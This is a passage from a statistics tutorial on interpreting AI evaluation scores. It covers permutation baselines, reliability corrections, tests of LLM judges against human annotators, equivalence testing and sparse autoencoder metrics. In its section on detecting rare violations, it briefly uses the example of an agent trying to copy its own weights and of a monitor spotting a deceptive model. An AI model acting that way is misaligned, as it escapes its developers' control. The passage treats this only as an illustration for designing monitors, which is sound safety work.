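The p-values are still valid, and repeating the layer search in every shuffle is still the right way to test whether the best match is better than chance. The calibrated maximum is less suitable for comparing models of different sizes, at least when chance levels vary between layers. For that comparison, researchers can fix the layers beforehand or choose a score with the same chance level in every layer, such as neighbour overlap.

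The corrected version of CKA should also suit this purpose because its chance level is zero everywhere, but the two studies disagree about it. Gröger and colleagues saw its trend fall from 0.65 to −0.01, whereas Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend by no more than 0.06 in any family. The first study measured the trend across all pairs and the second within families, which may explain some of the difference.

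### Items that can't be shuffled freely

A permutation baseline is valid only if the items are exchangeable, meaning that any pairing would be equally likely if there were no relation. Measurements taken over time are not exchangeable, because neighbouring moments resemble each other. Two unrelated series that both change slowly can easily drift in the same direction for a while. Shuffling removes this slow drift, so it makes such coincidences look rarer than they are and sets the cutoff too low.

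Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues faced this problem in *The Platonic Brain* (2026) with models of EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They slid one series of measurements along the other instead of shuffling it, and moved whatever ran off the end back to the start. This breaks the pairing but preserves the order of each series. The raw overlap between one family of EEG models and a family of vision models rose with the size of the EEG model. The baseline, which is the overlap after sliding, rose about as fast, so the larger models didn't show consistently more agreement above chance.

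Models from the same developer also break the rule, since they often share data and training methods. Suppose the 20 models in the safety comparison were five families of four almost identical versions. The team would effectively have five observations, and the cutoff would be about 0.81 instead of 0.38. The correlation of 0.60 would then have a calibrated score of 0. Models within a real family differ more than this, so the right cutoff is probably between these two values.

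When items are grouped, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling either within each group or whole groups, depending on the claim. Shuffling whole model families tests whether the metrics agree about which families are safer, while shuffling within families tests whether they agree about the versions within each family. Five whole families can be arranged in only 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value from shuffling them is about 0.008.

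A related problem arose when You and colleagues tested whether stricter distance rules weakened the trend with size, because each model appeared in many of their 204 pairs. They shuffled the size labels within each family and applied each new order to every comparison that involved those models. They calculated the result for all 17,280 possible orders of the language models. In astronomy, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) repeated the search across layers for each shuffle, but resampled whole model families before drawing conclusions across models.

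### The error level and the number of items

The calibrated score also depends on how often researchers are willing to let luck pass the cutoff. With 20 models, the choice makes a large difference:

| Share of shuffles above the cutoff | Cutoff | Calibrated score for 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.17 |

Gröger and colleagues reached the same conclusions at all three levels, but they used 1,024 items, and shuffled scores vary much less with that many items.

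The number of items matters for the same reason. A correlation of 0.60 would have a calibrated score of about 0.55 across 200 models but 0.36 across 20, although the metrics agree equally well in both cases. The calibrated score therefore reflects both the size of the agreement and the amount of evidence for it. A calibrated score of 0 does not rule out a real relation, because a comparison of 20 models will usually fail to detect a true correlation of 0.30.

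The raw neighbour-overlap score also changes with the number of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compared overlap on 1,024 and one million pairs of images and captions, and noted that the chance level shrinks as the set grows. Shi and colleagues measured the effect with 10 neighbours. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the chance level fell from 0.039 to 0.0006. The raw score dropped by about nine tenths, but it went from roughly twice the chance level to 14 times that level. Scores from sets of different sizes were more comparable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images.

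Waehner and colleagues subtract the average baseline score instead of the cutoff, so the result doesn't depend on the error level, and they report the p-value separately. For the two safety metrics, the average shuffled correlation is zero, so the result would be 0.60, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.003. If 0.60 was the highest correlation among 50 independent pairs, the highest shuffled correlation would average about 0.50, so the result would be about 0.10, with a p-value of about 0.12.

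## Comparing a score with the highest agreement that can be expected

Shuffled data and random models show how much agreement to expect when a claim is false. Measurement specialists also ask how much agreement to expect when the claim is completely true, and the answer is usually less than 1. If a safety metric gives the same model a slightly different score each time, its scores can't agree perfectly with another measure, or even with its own scores from a second run. A correlation of 0.60 is disappointing if 0.95 was possible, but close to the best possible result if the limit was 0.62.

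### The attainable maximum

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how noise limits a correlation in 1904. His argument treats each score as a true value plus random error:

1. Write the two metrics' scores as X = T + E and Y = U + F. T and U are the true values, meaning the averages over endless repetitions, and E and F are errors unrelated to the true values and to each other.
2. The reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from T, and the reliability of Y is the share that comes from U.
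3. The errors don't change how X and Y vary together, but they do make each score vary more. A correlation divides by that variation, so it shrinks.
4. The result is r(XY) = r(TU) · √(reliability of X · reliability of Y).

The true values can't correlate above 1, so the highest correlation to expect between two metrics is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the two safety metrics scored on 20 models, this is √(0.80 × 0.70), or about 0.75. Their correlation of 0.60 is 80% of that maximum.

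Dividing 0.60 by 0.75 also estimates the correlation between the true values as 0.80. Psychologists call this correction for unreliability. The corrected figure describes the properties that the metrics measure, but a developer who replaces one metric with the other will still be using noisy scores, so 0.60 better indicates how well the replacement would work.

### How far to trust the correction

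The correction makes an estimate larger but no more certain. Dividing both ends of the interval for the team's correlation by 0.75 gives a range from 0.29 to 1.10, although a correlation can't exceed 1. Even this range treats the reliabilities as exact. If the team estimated them by scoring the same 20 models twice, the 95% intervals for the two reliabilities run from about 0.55 to 0.92 and from about 0.37 to 0.87. If both reliabilities were at the low end, the attainable maximum would be 0.45, which is below the correlation the team observed. It would be 0.89 if both were at the high end.

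Weak results gain the most from the correction. Suppose another pair of metrics has reliabilities of 0.30 and 0.40 and correlates at only 0.30 across 20 models. The attainable maximum is 0.35, so the corrected correlation is 0.87, higher than the 0.80 for the first pair. But a correlation of 0.30 across 20 models isn't significantly different from zero (p is about 0.20), and dividing the ends of its confidence interval by the maximum gives −0.47 to 1.89. Reporting only the 0.87 would make a weak result from two unreliable metrics look like strong agreement.

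The team can check the correction by measuring more. If it averages k runs of a metric, the reliability of the average is:

k · reliability / [1 + (k − 1) · reliability]

Averaging four runs of each metric would raise the reliabilities from 0.80 to about 0.94 and from 0.70 to about 0.90. If the true values do correlate at 0.80, the averaged scores should correlate at about 0.74. If their correlation stays near 0.60, the correction was probably too large.

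The answer also depends on what the team repeats. Running the same prompts again measures the randomness in a model's responses but not the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. In *Eudaimonia*, a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reworded 18 prompts without changing their meaning. The verdict on the model's response changed in 71 of 324 comparisons, or 22%. Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording, but a team that never varies its prompts will tend to overestimate its reliabilities and set the attainable maximum too high.

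Shared errors cause the opposite problem. If the team calculates both metrics from the same sample of responses, an unusually bad sample will lower both scores. The formula then needs a second term:

r(XY) = r(TU) · √(reliability of X · reliability of Y) + r(EF) · √[(1 − reliability of X) · (1 − reliability of Y)]

If the errors in the running example correlate at 0.50, they account for about 0.12 of the observed correlation of 0.60, and the corrected correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.64. A stable bias is harder to detect, because an LLM judge that marks down every blunt answer will do so in each repetition, and its bias will count as reliability.

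### Noise in the attention debate

Interpretability researchers argued about a similar kind of noise in 2019. Attention is the part of a language model that gives each word a weight when the model combines information from a text, and many papers had presented these weights as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output when they removed the word. The correlations were often weak, which they took as evidence that attention doesn't explain a model's decisions. They also found that very different weights could produce almost the same output.

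They did have a standard of comparison for the correlations. Kendall's τ between the gradient and the removal test was, on average, more than 0.2 higher than between attention and the removal test. So noise in the removal test can't be the whole reason for attention's low scores, although the gradient was more likely to agree with the removal test because both measure how sensitive the output is to a word.

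Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that judging whether two sets of attention weights are surprisingly different requires knowing how much the weights vary anyway, so they retrained the same models with different random seeds. The weights barely changed on film reviews, but on medical records about diabetes, the weights for one of the two classes varied a lot between seeds, which made the alternative weights for that class less impressive.

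Their test is a good answer to the finding about alternative weights, but it is less relevant to the weak correlations. Jain and Wallace calculated each correlation within one trained model, so variation between seeds doesn't set a maximum for these correlations. Attention could differ completely from seed to seed and still match the gradient perfectly within every model. The relevant noise is in the measures themselves. For example, long texts contain many unimportant words whose ranking is nearly arbitrary, and Jain and Wallace acknowledged that such words could add noise to a rank correlation.

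### Human agreement as a bar for LLM judges

For LLM judges, researchers usually use the agreement between people in place of the highest attainable agreement. It seems unreasonable to expect a judge to agree with people more than people agree with one another.

A very good judge should correlate with a person more closely than two people correlate with each other. Suppose two equally careful people give grades that correlate at 0.80. Each person's grades then have a reliability of 0.80, and a judge that always gave the true grade would correlate with either person at √0.80, or about 0.89. A judge that reaches 0.80 is about as good as one more person, which may be all a team needs, but it is still below the maximum of about 0.89.

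Han and colleagues use human agreement in the second step of their test. Their three annotators had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another, and the researchers ask whether a judge would stand out in a group with them:

z = (judge's average kappa with the people − people's average kappa with one another) / standard deviation of the people's kappas

They call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1 (23 judges) and "super-consistent" if z is above 1 (four judges). They suggest that super-consistent judges may find the right answer more reliably than a single person does, or may miss subtleties that lead people to disagree. Agreement scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

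The z-scores should be read with caution because their standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people. The closer the three pairs' kappas are to one another, the stricter the test becomes, and if all three were the same, the standard deviation would be zero and z would be undefined. The published values also don't fit the baseline of 0.801. One judge has a kappa of 0.798, just below the baseline, but a z-score of +0.61. GPT-4.5, with a kappa of 0.806, is labeled "human-like", while a smaller model with 0.804 is labeled "super-consistent". Han and colleagues say that the human average changes with the judge in the group, but their formula for that average uses only pairs of people.

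Their first step required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three people's grades, which looks lenient by comparison. An average of three grades is more reliable than a single grade, so it is easier to match. If we treat the annotators' weighted agreement of 0.79 as the reliability of one person, another equally reliable person should correlate with the average at about 0.85. Only 13 of the 36 judges that passed the first step reached 0.85.

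In a simpler comparison, Huang and colleagues had six people label 90 chatbot responses, with two people labelling each response, and had the benchmark's judge, Claude Opus 4.6, label them too. The judge's kappa with people was 0.71, and people's kappa with one another was 0.76. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. That may be true, but with only 90 responses, a rough 95% interval for people's kappa with one another alone runs from 0.62 to 0.90.

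They then ran a second study with 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine behaviours. The overall figures were 0.65 for the judge and 0.73 for people, but the gap differed widely between behaviours:

| Behaviour | People with people | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Prolonging the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Deferring to the user | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Imitating human speech | 0.47 | 0.65 |
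| Expressing emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Each human figure is based on only 20 responses, so no single row is precise. The gap for flattery is more convincing than the rest because two other LLM judges, from OpenAI and Google, did even worse on it. The gap also matters for the benchmark's results, since flattery was among the three violations the judge reported most often.

### A test for replacing annotators

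A small, uncertain gap between a judge and people doesn't show that the judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test in which the LLM has to prove its case. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, count how many of the remaining people gave the same label as the LLM, and how many gave the same label as the person left out.
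2. Calculate ρ(LLM), the share of items on which the LLM did at least as well as that person, and ρ(person), the share on which the person did at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ(LLM) > ρ(person) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the LLM being cheaper and faster.
4. Repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

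The test statistic for each person is:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

For each of the n items, d is 1 if the person did better, −1 if the LLM did better and 0 if they tied. These values have mean d̄ and standard deviation s. The LLM wins if t is far enough below zero. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.

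Suppose the person did better on 20 of 100 items, the LLM did better on 12, and they tied on 68. Then d̄ is 0.08 and s is about 0.56. If the person is an expert, t is about −2.1 and p is about 0.02, so the LLM wins even though the expert did better. If the person is a crowd worker, t is about −0.4 and p is about 0.36, so the LLM doesn't win with the same results. The larger allowance for experts makes sense if they are expensive, but it means that an LLM said to be able to "replace experts" may be somewhat worse than they are.

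Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs on ten datasets. With the simplest prompts, none passed on two of them, which involved comparing chatbot conversations and rating summaries. On images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed when judging colour but had trouble with shape. When they varied ε for four of the LLMs, nearly all passed with values above 0.3 and nearly all failed below 0.05.

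In many datasets, different people label different items, and *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for such datasets. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label and measures the change in agreement among the three. The LLM passes if the data show that disagreement (1 minus the agreement score) rises by less than 10%. Of 201 LLM-dataset combinations, 71 passed.

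One of these datasets, a collection of small photographs, has known correct labels, and people get 94% of them right. Nine combinations of LLM and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. For this task, agreement with people was a good guide to accuracy.

### People who barely agree

If people's labels are mostly noise, matching them is easy and means little. Under the 10% rule, for example, an LLM may lower human agreement from 0.20 to 0.12, or from 0.05 to about −0.05. A judge that answers at random removes the agreement in two of the three pairs in each trio, so it cuts overall agreement to roughly a third. It would fail where human agreement is 0.20, because it lowers that to 0.07, but pass where human agreement is 0.05, because it lowers that to 0.02.

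In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that random judges started to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1. They therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. This excludes some real tasks, such as rating generated speech and video, where human agreement was 0.05 or less on three of their datasets.

Inconsistent people have the opposite effect on the earlier test. The noise in their labels makes it harder to show that the LLM is good enough, so the LLM tends to fail. Calderon and colleagues see this as a useful warning about the labels. Either way, the result is hard to interpret unless researchers also report how well people agreed.

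High human agreement doesn't remove the risk of shared mistakes. If people and an LLM both overrate confident answers, they will agree partly because both are wrong. Omar and colleagues say this limits every test that relies on human labels. In their simulations of a shared bias, though, LLMs that were worse than people still passed less than 5% of the time.

### LLM judges that agree with one another

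Two LLM judges can also share mistakes that people don't make. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NormasTCU*, asked four auditors at Brazil's federal audit court to rate how relevant legal documents were to 46 searches in Portuguese. Three LLMs, each with two different prompts, rated the same documents. These are the ranges of weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

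| Pair | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Two people | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| An LLM judge and a person | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The 0.91 comes from one model with two prompts, so it is closer to a measure of one judge's reliability than of agreement between separate judges. But even the two LLM judges that differed most agreed better with each other than any LLM judge did with any person. The LLM judges were all more lenient than the auditors. People rated 57% to 67% of documents irrelevant, while the LLM judges rated 26% to 52% irrelevant. A team that checked one LLM judge only against another would have missed this leniency.

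The leniency mattered less when Fernandes and colleagues used the labels to rank 15 search systems. When they scored systems by how high the first relevant document appeared, four of the six LLM judges produced rankings that had a Kendall correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from the averaged human labels. The correlations for individual auditors ranged from 0.77 to 0.92, partly because two of them had left many documents unrated. The LLM judges did worse on precision, the share of relevant documents among the first ten results, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87.

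### Pooled scores

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied chatbot responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Two people rated 64 responses on seven criteria and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. A jury of three LLMs, deciding by majority vote, had a kappa of 0.74 with the ratings the two people settled on after discussing their disagreements, which looks close to the agreement between the two people.

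The jury's kappa for single criteria ranged from 0.34, for noticing when a response embellished the user's delusion, to 0.97, for noticing when one failed to recommend professional help. The 0.74 is therefore of little use to a developer worried about chatbots that feed delusions, who should look at the 0.34 instead.

A pooled kappa can be high even if a judge cannot tell responses apart on any single criterion. Suppose people answer yes for 90% of responses on one criterion and for 10% on another. A judge that always answers yes on the first and no on the second agrees with them 90% of the time. Chance agreement is 50% when the two criteria are pooled, so the pooled kappa is 0.80, although kappa is zero within each criterion.

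The human benchmark in this study is also limited because the two raters had no clinical training, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge, though clinicians helped write the criteria. Matching the raters shows that the jury applies the criteria roughly as careful laypeople do, and a psychiatrist might apply them differently.

### Reviewing labels instead of making them

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), an LLM pipeline appears to exceed the level of agreement between human experts. The pipeline labelled steps in the reasoning of AI research agents, such as forming a hypothesis or running a test, and the links between those steps. Three experts checked 25 of the agents' records. They agreed with the pipeline on 95.7% of labels and with one another on 92.6%.

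Their kappa with one another was 0.067, close to zero. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of one category, a known problem for kappa, and prefer an adjusted version that gives 0.853. But with two categories, the adjusted version is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it adds no information beyond the raw agreement of 92.6%.

The rare category was "incorrect". The experts seem to have marked the pipeline's labels as correct or incorrect, which would make 95.7% the share of labels they accepted. In that case, the experts would almost automatically agree with the pipeline more than with each other. Each expert disagrees with the pipeline only on the labels they reject, while two experts disagree with each other whenever only one of them rejects a label. If they seldom reject the same labels, they will disagree with each other about twice as often as with the pipeline.

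The detailed figures fit this explanation. One expert accepted 92.8% of the labels for reasoning steps and another accepted 99.3%. If they had rejected labels at random at these rates, they would have agreed on 92.2%, and they agreed on 92.1%. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that they could tell which labels were wrong.

People also tend to accept labels they are shown. Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier Portuguese collection in which an expert's review fully matched the LLM's scores, and its creators warned of this bias. For a fair comparison with the pipeline, the experts would have to label the records before seeing its answers.

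## Setting the threshold by the decision the score must support

A judge that agrees with people as closely as they agree with one another may still make too many mistakes for a particular job. Some researchers therefore start from how the score will be used. They work out which mistakes would follow and how much harm those mistakes would do, and set the threshold where the harm becomes acceptable. Funder and Ozer recommend estimating consequences like this as an alternative to benchmarks.

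### From a correlation to a success rate

In *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (1982), Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin introduced the binomial effect size display, which turns a correlation into two success rates. It imagines 100 people who receive a treatment and 100 who don't, with half of the 200 doing well overall:

- success rate with the treatment = 50 + 100r/2
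- success rate without it = 50 − 100r/2

Their example was psychotherapy, whose average effect corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. The display shows this effect as a rise in the success rate from 34% to 66%, even though the correlation explains only about 10% of the variance (0.32 squared).

For the two safety metrics, which correlate at 0.60 across 20 models, the display gives 80% and 20%. The 80% overstates the chance that a model in the safer half on one metric is also in the safer half on the other, because the display fits variables with only two values and the metrics have continuous scores. Funder and Ozer note that dividing the correlation by 3 instead of 2 gives a close approximation for continuous scores, which lowers the chance to the 70% given earlier.

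The display also assumes that half of all cases succeed. Thompson and Schumacker (1997) found that it badly distorts effects when the success rate is far from 50%. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers in 1,000 tests, and none in another 1,000 tests with a filter. The correlation between using the filter and getting a harmless answer is 0.10, which the display converts to 55% harmless answers with the filter and 45% without. The real figures are 100% and 98%. Cohen's label for this correlation, "small", is also unhelpful, since the filter stopped every harmful answer.

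### Ranking and selecting models

For normally distributed scores, an exact formula gives the chance that two metrics put a random pair of models in the same order:

½ + arcsin(r)/π

At r = 0.60, this is about 70%. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, show that the same formula gives the chance that someone above average on one measure is above average on the other. They also extend it to any cutoff. In one example, a US military entrance test correlates at 0.767 with the ACT. Applicants who score above 22 on the ACT, slightly more than the national average, have an 83% chance of reaching the top half on the military test but only a 43% chance of reaching the top fifth. The correlation might therefore be high enough for recruiting to the regular army but too low for recruiting to an elite unit.

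Here are three such conversions for a developer who uses metric A in place of metric B. The last column is in standard deviations above the average model:

| Correlation | Random pair in the same order | Chance that a model in A's safest quarter is in B's | Average B score of the model that A ranks first of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 38% | 0.6 |
| 0.60 | 70% | 54% | 1.1 |
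| 0.80 | 80% | 68% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 86% | 77% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.9 |

The last column rises in direct proportion to the correlation. *A new coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) describes a correlation as a direct index of selective efficiency, provided that the relation is linear and the two distributions have similar shapes. So choosing models by metric A gains, on average, 60% of what the developer would gain by choosing them by metric B. About one time in ten, though, the model that A ranks first would be below average on B.

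The developer can use this to calculate a threshold. If the developer chooses the safest of 20 models by A instead of B, the chosen model will on average be (1 − r) × 1.87 standard deviations worse on B, where r is the correlation between A and B. If the developer can accept a loss of 0.5 standard deviations, the correlation must be at least 0.73, so 0.60 is too low. With only five models, the best is typically 1.16 standard deviations above average, so the potential loss is smaller and the threshold falls to 0.57. With 100 models, it rises to 0.80.

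A correlation that is too low for the final choice may be high enough for a shortlist. If the developer picks five of the 20 models by A and then measures only those five on B, the best of them will score about 1.7 on average. Measuring all 20 on B would give 1.9, and measuring five random models would give 1.2. The shortlist keeps most of the benefit with a quarter of the testing on B.

### Detecting rare violations

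Suppose a monitor catches 95% of violations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of harmless transcripts (its specificity). On a test set with equal numbers of each, its kappa would be 0.90, which is "almost perfect". Now suppose violations occur once in 1,000 transcripts, and the developer runs the monitor on 100,000 of them:

| | Violations | Harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 |
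| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

Whether 2% precision is enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews each flagged transcript for two minutes, the developer spends about 1.8 hours per violation found, which is reasonable if a violation means that an agent tried to copy its own weights. If each alarm automatically suspends a customer's account, 98% of the suspensions will be mistakes. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a violation is more than 53 times the harm of a false alarm (4,995 false alarms / 95 violations caught).

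The monitor is even less suitable for estimating how common violations are. It flags about 5.1% of transcripts, but only 0.1% contain violations. The developer can correct for known error rates, but if the specificity were 94.9% instead of the assumed 95%, the corrected estimate would roughly double.

### The smallest effect that matters

These calculations lead to what psychologists call the smallest effect size of interest, the smallest result that would matter for the purpose at hand. Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018) explain in *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* how to choose one, preferably from something measurable. In one study they describe, the skin on 22 women's faces became redder during the fertile phase of their cycles. The researchers had expected the redness to attract men, but the change was too small for men to see, which counted against the theory. Another team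 asked 1,039 patients when they felt their depression had improved, and used the answers to find the smallest meaningful change on a depression questionnaire.

If no such measurement exists, Lakens and his coauthors recommend weighing costs against benefits. They consider a general benchmark, such as Cohen's value for a medium effect, the weakest justification.

Once researchers have chosen a smallest effect, they can use an equivalence test to check whether a result is too small to matter:

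1. Before seeing the data, set a lower and an upper bound, so that any effect between them is too small to matter.
2. Test whether the true effect is above the lower bound.
3. Test whether it is below the upper bound.
4. If both tests are significant, conclude that any effect is too small to matter.

At the 0.05 level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds.

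Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which researchers tire people by making them carry heavy boxes and want to show that this doesn't affect their mood. They decide that a difference of less than half a point on the mood scale is too small to matter, and they observe a difference of −0.32. With 15 people in each group, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the true difference could be zero or large enough to matter. With 200 in each group and the same averages, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142, so the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

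*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that equivalence testing also works for correlations. One study of 231 people found a correlation of −0.04 between two sets of moral dilemmas, both meant to measure concern for the greater good. With bounds of −0.18 and 0.18, the equivalence test gives a p-value of 0.015, so the researchers can conclude that the two sets have little in common. A non-significant result from an ordinary test would not justify that conclusion.

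Claims of strong agreement need the reverse, called a minimum-effect test, which checks whether the true score is above the smallest score that matters. Suppose the team with the two safety metrics decided in advance that it needed a correlation of 0.70 to replace one with the other. With 20 models, it would need to observe a correlation of about 0.85 or more to show that the true correlation is above 0.70, and about 0.44 or less to show that it is below. Its observed 0.60 falls between these values, so the team can't conclude either. If the true correlation is 0.80, the team would need about 120 models for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 0.70.

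A non-inferiority test allows a new method to be worse than the old one by up to a set margin. The alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues works this way, with ε as the margin.

### The dispute over small effects

If the threshold depends on consequences, even a very low score could be enough. Psychologists disagree about how readily to accept similar claims that small effects matter. In *Small Effects* (2022), Friedrich Götz, Samuel Gosling and Peter Rentfrow call small effects "the indispensable foundation for a cumulative psychological science". They compare psychology with genetics, where many genes each contribute a little to a trait, and argue that most psychological causes are probably small too. If so, journals that demand large effects would reward exaggerated results and overlook real ones. They add that small effects can matter when they build up over time or reach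 many people.

Funder and Ozer illustrate how small effects accumulate with a calculation by the psychologist Robert Abelson. A baseball player's skill correlates at only about 0.06 with the result of a single turn at bat, but a player bats about 550 times in a season. The formula for averaging repeated measurements implies a correlation of about 0.80 between skill and the season's average.

A monitor that is only slightly better than chance on one response could identify a deceptive model after several hundred responses, provided its errors are independent. But more responses won't correct a consistent bias, such as scoring formal writing as deceptive.

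In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (2022), Primbs, Pennington and colleagues reject the comparison with genetics. Geneticists can accurately measure a finite list of genes, while psychologists have neither a complete list of causes nor instruments precise enough to separate small effects from measurement error. Primbs and colleagues also blame exaggerated results on the demand for statistical significance, not on a demand for large effects. Most importantly, they argue that anyone who calls a small effect important needs evidence, or at least reasoning that others could prove wrong.

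They apply this to the best-known example, the correlation of 0.03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack. Wearing a bulletproof vest also correlates weakly with survival across a whole population, because few people get shot, but it makes a large difference to those who do. Similarly, the aspirin correlation is small because most people in the study would never have had a heart attack. A psychologist who tests a treatment for depression usually recruits only depressed people, so the same explanation doesn't apply to a small effect there.

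In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues argue that researchers who call an effect important should say which mechanisms they expect to operate and why others won't cancel them out. Repetition, knock-on effects and a large audience can make an effect matter more, but people can also get used to a stimulus, resist it or return to their earlier state. By February 2022, 31 of the 48 articles citing Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow had used the paper to justify calling an effect important, and none of the 48 discussed arguments against the importance of the effect they had observed.

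Suppose a change in training raises a model's rate of harmful answers from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The correlation between the change and a harmful answer is about 0.004. With ten million conversations a day and one answer in each, that is 1,000 more harmful answers daily. To show that this increase is serious, the developer would also have to find out how many of these answers a later filter would stop and how many would help someone do harm. The developer can answer both questions, so it doesn't have to rely on the general principle that small effects add up.

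The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both reject labels that ignore context. In *Effect sizes and what to make of them* (2024), Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow propose either better benchmarks for each context or no benchmarks. Their critics are right that anyone who claims an effect is important should have to argue for it, because almost any effect could matter somewhere.

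### Consequences of interpretability scores

OpenAI made an early attempt to give interpretability scores a practical meaning in its 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons. It described explanations that scored at least 0.8 as accounting for most of a neuron's behaviour on the text that activated it most strongly. But if "most" means more than half of the variance, a correlation of 0.71 would be enough. The 0.8 cutoff was useful for counting good explanations, but it didn't show when an explanation was reliable enough to use for auditing or editing a model.

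In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to a consequence in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They expressed the error in an SAE's reconstructions as an equivalent loss of training compute:

1. They replaced the activations at one point in the model with the SAE's reconstructions and let the model continue predicting text.
2. They measured the model's loss, which is higher when its predictions are worse.
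3. They used the known relation between training compute and loss to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

When reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features replace GPT-4's activations, the loss rises to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This comparison gives a developer a much better idea of what the reconstruction leaves out than a percentage of explained variance does. However, the loss is an average over ordinary text, where deception is rare, so losing information about deception would barely affect it. A developer who wants to use the SAE to detect deception needs to know whether it preserves that information.

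Researchers have since moved towards testing SAEs on the tasks people want them for, such as the probing and causal editing tests that Korznikov and colleagues used. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared the interpretability scores of 90 SAEs with how well their features steered a model's output. The Kendall correlation was about 0.30, which means the two measures ranked roughly 65% of SAE pairs in the same order. Someone who wants to steer a model should therefore measure steering directly.

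### A null baseline of 1% instead of zero

A comparison with a null baseline can also require a minimum effect. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent's conclusions about data are trustworthy in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They asked OpenAI's Codex a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets, to be answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times on versions with every column shuffled. A positive conclusion passed if the average answer on the real data was significantly above 50 and the two sets of answers overlapped by less than 20%. Five of the 11 datasets passed.

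Rewolinski and colleagues then replaced the shuffled data with simulated data in which the predictors explained 1% of the variance in the outcome, equivalent to a correlation of 0.10. They pointed out that a school deciding whether to hire more teachers needs to know whether smaller classes help enough to justify the cost, not just whether they help at all. Two of the five datasets no longer passed, one on whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards and the other on mortgage lending.

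Both failed because the agent also tended to answer yes on the simulated data. In a large dataset, a relation that explains 1% of the variance can easily be statistically significant, and the agent seems to have treated significance as sufficient for a yes. Its yes therefore doesn't distinguish a meaningful effect from a tiny one, though the real effects may still explain 1% of the variance or more.

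The choice of 1% also had little to do with any decision. Rewolinski and colleagues applied it to every dataset, so it did not account for the cost of hiring a teacher. Racial bias among referees might be worth correcting even if it explains less than 1% of the variance.

### Research with no single decision in view

Much research isn't meant to support one particular decision. A team that reports how well two safety metrics agree can't know whether a reader will use the result to approve a model, choose a supplier or plan another study, so any costs it assumed would be partly invented. Lakens, Scheel and Isager also accept that costs and benefits are subjective, and that the smallest effect of interest will therefore differ between researchers, between fields and over time. Two careful teams could disagree about whether the same score is enough.

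Authors can deal with this by stating a range of uses and how well the score supports each one. Anvari and colleagues similarly note that one finding may apply in many contexts, and recommend that authors spell out their assumptions so that others can check them. For the two safety metrics, such a statement could look like this, with B scores again in standard deviations above average:

| Use of metric A in place of B | Result if r = 0.60 | Range for correlations from 0.21 to 0.82 |
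|---|---|---|
| Saying which of two models is safer | same answer as B 70% of the time | 57% to 81% |
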